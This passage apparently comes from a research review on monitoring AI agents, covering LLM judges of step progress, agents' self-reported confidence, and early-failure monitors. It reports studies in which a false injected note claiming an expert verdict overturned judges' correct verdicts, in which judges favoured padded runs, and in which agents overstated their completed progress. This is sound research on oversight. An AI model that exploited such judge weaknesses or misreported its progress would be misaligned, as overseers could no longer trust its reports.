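Wang and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the average of two F1 scores, one that treats "yes" as the answer to be detected and one that treats "no" that way:

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\tfrac12\left(F_1^{\text{yes}}+F_1^{\text{no}}\right).$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" (the subgoal is feasible) and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. About 85% of the steps target a feasible subgoal, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right about 85% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.92 for "yes" but 0 for "no", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.46.

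In an early design, the judge received a separate request for each step, with a list of the subgoals targeted so far. This was closer to what a live monitor would need. In the final design, the judge answers all the questions about a run in a single request that includes every screenshot. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle such requests. The three versions, from most to least expensive, are Sol, Terra and Luna. The middle four columns of the table give macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

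| Judge | Targeted subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Subgoals with correct final status | Cost for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% | – |
| Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% | $250 |
| Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8% | $189 |
| Terra, maximum reasoning | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% | $155 |
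| Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% | $15 |

With maximum reasoning, Sol is almost as good as a second person at identifying the targeted subgoal and recognizing when it is complete. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed is off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the second person. But Sol is far worse than the second person at judging progress and feasibility, even though the progress score excludes steps where the judge had already misidentified the subgoal or its feasibility.

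Wang and colleagues suspect that these two labels are more subjective. A menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an edit that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug counts as progress. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because two people working separately agreed on most of these steps.

Sol also answers too rarely that a subgoal is infeasible, and more reasoning makes this error worse. People gave that label to 15.3% of steps, while Sol gave it to 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. The instructions may matter too. The annotators had detailed rules about what counts as progress, but the judge was asked only whether each step advances the subgoal.

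Reasoning helps most with judging completion, where it raised Sol's score from 67.8 to 94.3. A bigger model helps most with judging progress, where Luna scored 52.8 and a coin toss would score just under 50. A developer who only wants to know which subgoals are done can therefore use Luna, at about 5 cents per run. Finding out which steps helped would require Sol, at about 82 cents, and the answers would still be unreliable. Extra reasoning can be better value than a bigger model. Terra with maximum reasoning scored slightly higher on average than Sol with medium reasoning and cost 22% less.

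### Using the judge to grade agents

Wang and colleagues then used Sol, with maximum reasoning, to grade 14 agents. An agent passes a task if it completes every subgoal that people marked as feasible. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Feasible subgoals completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | $3.36 |
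| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | $0.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | $0.20 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | $1.04 |

On the original OSWorld, whose tasks are shorter, Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% and MiniMax M3 scores 75.2%. The new tasks therefore separate these two agents much more clearly. The two-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is about six tasks and could easily be chance.

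Four Claude models passed more tasks than Sol did, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Sol doesn't favour itself as a judge. But the three GPT-5.6 agents rank highest by share of subgoals completed, which weakens that argument. Only human labels for these agents' runs could settle the question, and the existing ones cover a different set of runs.

A whole task is also harder to judge than a single subgoal. Sol judges 94.1% of subgoals correctly, and an average task has 9.2 of them. If its errors fell at random, it would judge every subgoal correctly in only about 57% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figure should be higher, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often Sol and the annotators agree on whether a whole task passed.

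The step labels reveal problems that a final check would miss. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps stuck on irrelevant actions. A detour that long is easy to confirm by looking at the run. Small differences between agents in the share of useful steps, such as 86.5% for Opus 5 and 89.6% for Opus 4.8, are much less reliable because they depend on the judge's weak progress labels.

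### Finding the first mistake

*AgentProcessBench*, from March 2026, tests judges on agents that act through text and tools, such as search engines, command lines and customer-service systems. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by five agents and asked 20 models to label each step as correct (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). The judge sees the whole run but is told to assess each step using only what the agent could have known at the time.

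Each judge was scored on the share of steps it labeled correctly and the share of runs in which it found the first wrong step or correctly found none. These are the scores for some of the judges.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First mistake located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
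| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.3% | 40.2% |

Labelling every step +1 would be right roughly 60% of the time, and the small models do no better. The best judge is close to human level on this measure. When new annotators relabelled 100 runs without seeing any model's suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. Even the newest of these judges came out almost a year ago, and current models would probably do better.

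Locating the first mistake is harder than judging individual steps because one early error often spoils everything after it. A judge can tell that the later steps are wrong without noticing where the errors began. But a user who wants to step in during a run needs to know about the first mistake before the agent builds on it. On the longest quarter of the runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points on the first mistake.

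Both Gemini and Qwen gave too many +1 labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps. It is often unclear until later whether a search that found little was worth doing. The judges also overlooked small factual errors and broken rules buried in long texts, repeated attempts at something that had already failed, and calls to the wrong tool. They sometimes marked down a correct step for breaking a rule that didn't exist.

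More specific questions seem to help. *ClawTrack* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rubric for scoring several aspects of each turn. On a sample of 50 turns, its scores correlated at 0.91 with those of human experts. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of the individual criteria in a rubric.

The judge still needs to see how the steps relate to each other. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, compared a judge that reads the whole run with one that looks at each screenshot separately and counts a criterion as met if any screenshot shows evidence for it. The second approach can overcount partial progress, for example by giving credit for an item that the agent put in a shopping basket and later removed.

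### Reading the record or inspecting the result

A judge that only reads the record has to trust that the record contains the evidence. If the migration agent reports that every customer is in the new system, a judge with access to the database can count them. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps, using 516 runs on 155 tasks. For the database, file and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge query the database, open files or operate the desktop. For research tasks, the judge could search the web.

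The same model did much better with these tools. GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, so a strong model without tools can still beat a weaker one with them. The benefit varied widely by type of task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations, where the record may not show exactly how a slide ended up, but less than 2 on databases.

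These scores are less impressive than they look. On a set with equal numbers of successful and failed runs, a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67. The file and database tasks are roughly balanced, and GPT-5-mini scored only 67.5 and 67.3 on them even with tools. However, F1 doesn't count correct rejections of failed runs, so the judge may be more useful than this comparison suggests.

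Allowing the judge more rounds of inspection raised the scores, especially when the original limit was low. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

*AJ-Bench* covers only finished runs, but the same approach could work during a task. The judge would need read-only access to the environment or a copy of it, so that its checks couldn't change the agent's work.

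### Judging whole runs on phones and websites

Most research on LLM judges covers only how they judge whether a finished run succeeded. Judges that look only at the outcome miss some faults along the way, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) discusses. The research is still useful for understanding step judges because many of the design choices are the same. Fan and colleagues also found that models better at judging final outcomes tended to be better at judging steps, with a correlation of 0.81.

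In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by phone agents in 59 apps and tested six judging methods with five language models. Accuracy against the final human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as people agreed with each other.

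The top score came from a simple method that shows the judge the agent's actions and up to 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the run. With GPT-5-mini, this method was as accurate as the best of the more elaborate ones and used about a sixth as many tokens. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 90.8% with up to 48 screenshots and 83.8% with only the final one. Adding a text description of the interface made little difference once the judge had enough screenshots.

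Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of the five more elaborate methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs. In 30 of them, the judges had rejected a successful run, most often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and in 71 the judges had accepted a failed run, often when the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest".

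Requiring more methods to pass a run before accepting it lets through fewer failures but rejects more successes. When GPT-5-mini accepted a run if at least three of the six methods passed it, 90.0% of the accepted runs were successes, and it accepted 93.3% of all successes. When five had to pass it, 95.1% of the accepted runs were successes, but it accepted only 67.4% of all successes.

The quality of the judge also affected training. In one experiment, an agent trained on a program's verdicts reached a success rate of 54.6% on easy phone tasks. Three other agents, each trained on a different language model's verdicts, reached best rates of 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%. The most accurate language model judge produced the best agent of the three.

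Results for judges looked much worse in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each one passed had actually failed. In one such run, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the right cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

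Newer judges seem better, but comparing their precision exaggerates the improvement, because precision also depends on how many runs succeed. On three of the web benchmarks, the agents' average success rates were between about 15% and 38%, while 53% of the phone runs succeeded. If 30% of the web runs succeeded overall, the best GPT-4o judge, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, passed about 15% of the failed runs. With the same error rates on the phone data, its precision would have been about 86%.

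The simple judge that Lù and colleagues designed saw only the final page or screenshot, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. In one of their tests, it was less precise with both page text and a screenshot than with a screenshot alone. Judges can now compare dozens or hundreds of screenshots, and researchers have begun to test them on individual steps.

### Measured biases

The GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues tested was generally too lenient. On WebArena, it put the success rate of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL at 52.6%, while experts put it at 33.3%.

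Judges can also reward unnecessary work. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges comparing two runs often preferred one with irrelevant tool calls to one with a short, direct answer. Their accuracy dropped sharply on runs longer than 32,000 tokens, where several did worse than chance. An agent that adds unnecessary steps could therefore look more diligent and be harder to assess.

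*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test of this preference for length, which adds repeated steps to a correct run and checks whether the judge prefers the original. Other tests change a single value in a tool call, such as the city in a weather query, and check whether the judge notices. KC gives no results for agent runs. In a similar padding test on written answers, a small Qwen model preferred the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi, based on 40 comparisons in each language.

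The order in which a judge sees two runs can also affect its verdict. In a training run described in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge chose the run it saw first about 60% of the time. Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring either run on average, but makes individual verdicts noisier.

A judge with tools can still be swayed by someone else's conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges on five sets of tasks. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that were correct without it. Even a tentative remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10%.

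In one case, the judge queried a migrated database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and scored the run 0.99 without the note. With the note, it found the same 200 rows but failed the run with a score of 0.70. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had likewise investigated and reached the right conclusion before adopting the note's verdict. On four of the five sets, it was easier to make judges reject good work than to make them accept bad work.

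In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the supposed source of the claim. The claim had the largest effect when attributed to an expert and the smallest when attributed to an earlier LLM judge, but even then it changed the results substantially. A monitor that checks a run every few steps and includes its previous verdicts in each new prompt may therefore keep repeating an early mistake.

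## Can an agent judge its own progress?

Having a second model reread a long run every few steps takes a lot of compute, and the agent has already processed the whole history. The way to use that knowledge with the least extra compute is to ask the agent to state its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100, with each action.

Token probabilities don't require a question at all. A language model gives each token it writes a probability, and if the tokens in one step have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, their perplexity is

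$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means it was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how sure the model was about what to write, which is only loosely related to whether its plan will work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, made better use of token probabilities by condensing those from an entire run into 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, and training a small model on runs with known results. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model's AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence. However, it judged finished runs rather than runs in progress.

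Measuring agreement between repeated runs also requires finished runs, since an unfinished run has no answer to compare. Fresh attempts would show how hard the task is for this agent, but not whether the current attempt has gone wrong. The agent could instead continue the current attempt several times, but that requires a copy of the environment.

### Why confidence halfway through predicts so little

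In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues measured how well these signals predict failure at each point in a run. They tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions: 200 from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times and could make up to 80 calls per attempt to a search engine and a tool for reading web pages.

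At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The main prompt asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not whether the run would succeed. The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues asked one of the models about final success in two different ways, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the weak forecasts. The wording matters more for their calibration figures, because an agent can be right that its next search will be useful and still fail to answer the question. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

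Li and colleagues attribute the weak forecasts to "path switching", in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent had to identify a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to the Nobel Prize clue and 55% when it combined the clues. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and finally 95%. A rule that stopped the run when confidence fell below 60% would have ended it just before the agent found him.

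Such switches are common. On BrowseComp, 86.8% of runs contained at least one, with an average of 8.5 per run. The figures were 69.7% and 4.7 for the Chinese questions, and 36.9% and 1.3 for Humanity's Last Exam. These are undercounts, because the detector looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found only about three-quarters of the switches that people had marked.

The correlation between confidence and the result was below 0.15 before the last switch in a run and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions cause more switches and could also make confidence less informative, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for one model within groups of similarly difficult questions. AUROC still rose after the last switch, from 0.49 to 0.74 on the hardest group and from 0.57 to 0.77 on the easiest.

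This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence of every kind. Users also can't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during a run whether a switch will be the last.

An agent's confidence midway through a task is more useful in programming, where its actions change files and it can't abandon an approach so freely. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents switched approaches in only half of the runs. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on the two kinds of work.

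| Model and work | 20% of steps | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7, command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

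All these figures compare runs of different tasks, so part of the early signal may just be the agent detecting that a task is hard.

### Restarting or stepping in

If an agent's confidence becomes informative only at the end of a run, a developer may do better to wait until then to act on it. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods on the research questions. One makes the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence during the run drops below 80%. The other lets the agent finish and restarts it from scratch if its final confidence is below 90%, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten runs in total.

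Restarting was more accurate for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. The other method relied on the halfway signal, which barely distinguished runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. A 90% threshold halfway through flagged 96% of the runs that later failed, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same threshold flagged 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

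The result depends on the agent being able to restart with little loss. A search agent doesn't change the web, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. An agent that has half-migrated a customer database can't start again unless someone has kept a copy. The experiment also compares only two methods, and a better midway signal might change the result. In a small test by Li and colleagues, an outside model monitoring for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

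### Estimates before, during and after a task

Software repair offers a more direct test, because the model can be asked for the probability of final success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The same model did the work and made the estimates, but it made them as a separate agent that could read files and couldn't run tests. This agent estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the run, and after seeing the finished change.

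The table gives the average estimates. In the last column, the prompt told the model to look for bugs before answering.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

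Gemini succeeded 22% of the time but estimated its success rate at 77% after seeing its finished work. Before starting, it predicted a 99% success rate, so these initial estimates hardly distinguished one task from another.

During the run, confidence fell towards the true success rate, and Claude's fell below it, from 58% to 17%. A user could not tell from this drop that a run was failing, because the estimates fell just as much when the run was going well. Between the first and last of these checks, Claude's fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet".

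Claude's average then jumped from 17% to 61% once it saw a finished change. The work can't have improved that much in the last quarter of the run, so the number depends heavily on whether the model is looking at a complete repair, which seems more plausible than a half-finished one whether or not it works.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered every model's estimates and improved calibration. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points for good and bad changes alike, and simply rescaling the original estimates would have worked better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that the search found real problems. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that in fact failed. When told to look for problems, the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field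 and gave 25%.

However, each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so none of the differences in AUROC between prompts is statistically reliable. The AUROCs for estimates made before and after the work were all between 0.51 and 0.64. Bug-hunting also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

An earlier study found the opposite trend. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models predicted the result significantly better after finishing than after their first step. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. In this study each agent judged its own work as it went, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave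 the record to a separate copy of the agent. That may be why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, though the models and tasks also differed.

### Better forecasts, worse progress reports

An agent can judge correctly what it has done so far and still be wrong about whether it will succeed, or vice versa. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in the same runs. Eight multimodal models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, carried out 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices, such as finding bread, eating it and lying down. At each round, the agent listed the requirements it had met so far, described what its last action had changed, and predicted which requirements it would have met by the end. The simulator's records provided the correct answers.

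In about half the runs, the simulator also introduced a problem, such as a dropped object or a door that didn't respond. It gave no error message, so the agent had to notice the problem from its next view of the room and the accompanying list of visible objects.

The models first forecast near-complete success, and these forecasts became more accurate as the run went on, but their judgements of current progress got worse. Late in the run, all eight models overestimated what they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

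Yang and colleagues suggest that reporting progress gets harder as an agent works. At the start, an agent that reports having completed nothing is almost always right. Later, some requirements are met and others aren't, and the agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether earlier results still hold. They suggest that forecasting gets easier, because fewer actions remain and the agent knows the results of more of its actions.

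The error in an agent's progress report and the error in its forecast must also be equal at the last step, because the current state is then the final outcome and both questions have the same answer. Suppose an agent will meet two of a task's four requirements but will finish believing it has met three. At the start, it correctly reports that it has met none and forecasts that it will meet all four, which is wrong by two. At the end, it answers three to both questions and is wrong by one each time. The error in its progress report has grown from zero to one while the error in its forecast has shrunk from two to one, although both final answers come from the same mistaken view of its work.

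Many of the mistakes came from counting steps that achieved nothing as progress. Models gave credit for actions on the wrong object, preparations such as opening a cupboard, and conditions that had already been true. They also failed to notice when progress was lost. In one run, a piece of bread fell from the agent's hand, and the model concluded from the empty hand that the agent had eaten the bread, even though it was lying in view on the floor.

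Such errors also affected the models' forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Most models were more confident in their correct progress judgements than in their wrong ones, even within a single run, so a user could use this confidence to choose which reports to check.

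Customer-service agents have trouble even judging what stage a task has reached. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. They compared each label with the state of the simulated customer's account and phone.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 judged their own progress correctly 91% to 99% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between. Most of the wrong labels named a stage that the agent had already passed. The newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less accurate after finishing than midway. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task check once the researchers ignored a formatting error, but it recognized only 48% of completed tasks as complete.

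These errors don't necessarily mean that the agents had lost track of the work. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues told the models the true stage, but this generally didn't close the gap. The models often left out the report or went straight to the next action. A developer who relies on an agent's progress reports therefore needs to count missing reports as well as wrong ones.

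### Training agents to revise their estimates

Asking an agent to assess its progress can make it worse at the task. In a pilot study on WebShop, the simulated online shop, Ma and colleagues had agents estimate their progress before choosing each action. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. When the prompt included example runs whose progress had been marked in hindsight, success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. With random numbers in place of those marks, success was 57.8% and 45.3%, so for GPT-5.1 much of the benefit came from seeing any examples at all.

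Their training method, RePro, is meant to build that hindsight into the agent by having it revise its estimates once it knows the result. Suppose the agent bought a wireless mouse in four steps and first estimated its progress at 10%, 35%, 70% and 90%. Knowing that the purchase succeeded, it might revise these to 0%, 40%, 80% and 100%.

Training starts with examples of such revisions written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewards finishing the task, along with a small bonus for each step based on the revised estimates. If $p_t$ is the revised estimate at step $t$, the bonus is

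$$r_t = 0.1\,(p_{t+1}-p_t).$$

For the mouse, the first three steps earn 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. Another reward encourages the agent to make estimates during the run that match its revised ones, so that it learns to predict how it will judge its progress in hindsight.

The bonuses for a whole run add up to $0.1\,(p_T-p_1)$, so the intermediate estimates cancel out of the total. They can still change which steps get the credit, because the training method also compares actions taken from the same situation and gives more weight to rewards that come soon after an action.

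Compared with agents that also reported their progress but trained without the hindsight rewards, RePro raised average success on WebShop by 8.98, 11.57 and 5.82 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. On ALFWorld, success rose by 17.5 points for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, and on the puzzle game Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 7.6 points. The initial examples account for some of the gain, but when agents trained on those examples and then with ordinary reinforcement learning, their best WebShop results were still 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro's.

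Better task performance doesn't show that the progress estimates are accurate, and the benchmarks have no correct intermediate values to compare them with. Ma and colleagues therefore measured the average gap between the estimates for successful and failed runs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was 1.1 points without RePro and 31.6 with it.

But this comparison doesn't show whether the agent became any better at judging an unfinished run, because the first figure comes from estimates made during the run and the second from estimates made after the agent had learned the result. The prompt for the revision states that the last step of a successful run should be near 100. A model that ignored every action and wrote high numbers for successes and low numbers for failures would do very well on this measure. The measure would also penalize an honest estimate of 80% for a run that completed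 most of the task before failing.

Another approach is to train the estimates made during the run directly against the result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent at each step with

$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is its stated confidence as a fraction and $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If 30% of runs succeed from a given point, a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and a confidence of 0.8 earns only 0.54.

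In ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of task success. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since lowering every estimate would also shrink the gap. But the agent also got somewhat better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward.

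In ALFWorld, Hathidara found that training helped the agent recognize hard tasks but did not detectably change its within-task AUROC early in a run. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised within-task AUROC during the first few steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full run.

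## Can a monitor tell early that a run will fail, and does acting on the warning help?

An agent judging its own run has little to go on besides that run's history, while an outside monitor can also draw on thousands of finished runs with known results. Several teams built such monitors in 2026, mostly to stop paying for runs that were going to fail.

### Monitors trained on finished runs

Shi and colleagues cut the cost of benchmarks with EarlyEval, a system that uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. In training, every prefix of a finished run is labeled with the run's final result. The inputs are several hundred numbers that describe the prefix, such as how many files the agent has edited, how long ago it last ran a test and whether it keeps repeating a search. EarlyEval ends the run as soon as either set of trees predicts its outcome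 with enough confidence.

On SWE-bench Verified, a confidence threshold of 95% stopped about 35% of runs. The recorded results were right 95% of the time, and the agents took 26% fewer steps. Each agent's measured success rate shifted by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. A threshold of 75% saved 63% of the steps but shifted success rates by 4.1 points. On two other benchmarks, the savings were between 18% and 25%, mostly from predicted failures. Comparing the agent's work with the reference solution made little difference, since the saving on SWE-bench Verified was still 24.7% without it.

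EarlyEval was tested on agents that were not in its training data, but that data came from other agents' attempts at the same benchmark. The trees could therefore learn which kinds of task agents usually fail. That is fine for cheap benchmarking, where only the recorded result has to be right.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of activities, such as "search, edit, search, execute", and records which activity follows which. This produces a finite-state machine with one state per activity plus a starting state. For this sequence, it has arrows from search to edit, from edit back to search, and from search to execute. Each move gets a probability based on how often past runs followed that arrow, so a run with many unlikely moves stands out. A classifier combines measures of how unlikely the moves are with other measures,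 such as how often the agent met errors in each state.

On complete runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.941 for customer-service tasks at a simulated telecom company and 0.799 for a collection of programming runs. The live version for programming used two simple rules, which raised their alarms after 32% of the run on average and had an F1 score of 0.904. It is less useful than that score suggests, because 84.3% of the runs in the collection failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.914. The published precision and recall imply that the rules flagged about 84% of the successful runs and 95.5% of the failed ones.

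Precog-RM, a model by Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compares a run with earlier runs of the same task. It condenses the agent's actions and the environment's responses into a single point in a 128-dimensional space. It then finds the average point of the task's known successes and the average point of its known failures. If the new run is at distance $D_S$ from the first and $D_F$ from the second, its estimated chance of success is

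$$\hat q=\frac{e^{-D_S}}{e^{-D_S}+e^{-D_F}}.$$

With distances of 1 and 3, for example, the estimate is 0.88. Precog-RM works on tasks outside its training data, but it needs some labelled runs of each new task. Given about 33 of them, it ranked the task's other complete runs with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the agent.

A second version judges runs in progress and stops one only when its estimate is above 0.9 or below 0.1. On customer-service tasks, it stopped 45% of the runs, judged 84% of those correctly and saved 20% of all steps. On function-calling tasks, it stopped 37%, judged 90% of those correctly and saved 16%. If the stopped runs were of typical length, most were therefore past the halfway point when stopped. In simulated medical consultations, its verdicts were close to chance at every threshold.

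Labelled runs of the same task are plentiful in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts each task many times. Gill and colleagues let Precog-RM end training runs early and used its prediction as the reward. One setting cut computation by 47.3%. The trained agent solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. A more cautious setting cut computation by 10.1% with no loss in performance.

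### Hard tasks and failing runs

Precog-RM's AUROC compares only runs of the same task. Most published figures mix runs of different tasks, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed in October 2026 can be misleading. Their example had an easy task solved nine times in ten and a hard one solved once in ten. A predictor that knew only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.90, even though it couldn't distinguish between runs of the same task.

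| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The predictor earns 90 of 100 points, almost all of them for comparing one task with the other. In general,

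$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same agent made both runs on the same task. Here $w$ is 0.18, the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and the AUROC for the other pairs is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.90 again.

With hundreds of tasks, $w$ is close to zero. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was never above 0.0007. If a monitor went from guessing to perfection within every task while its comparisons between tasks stayed the same, its overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

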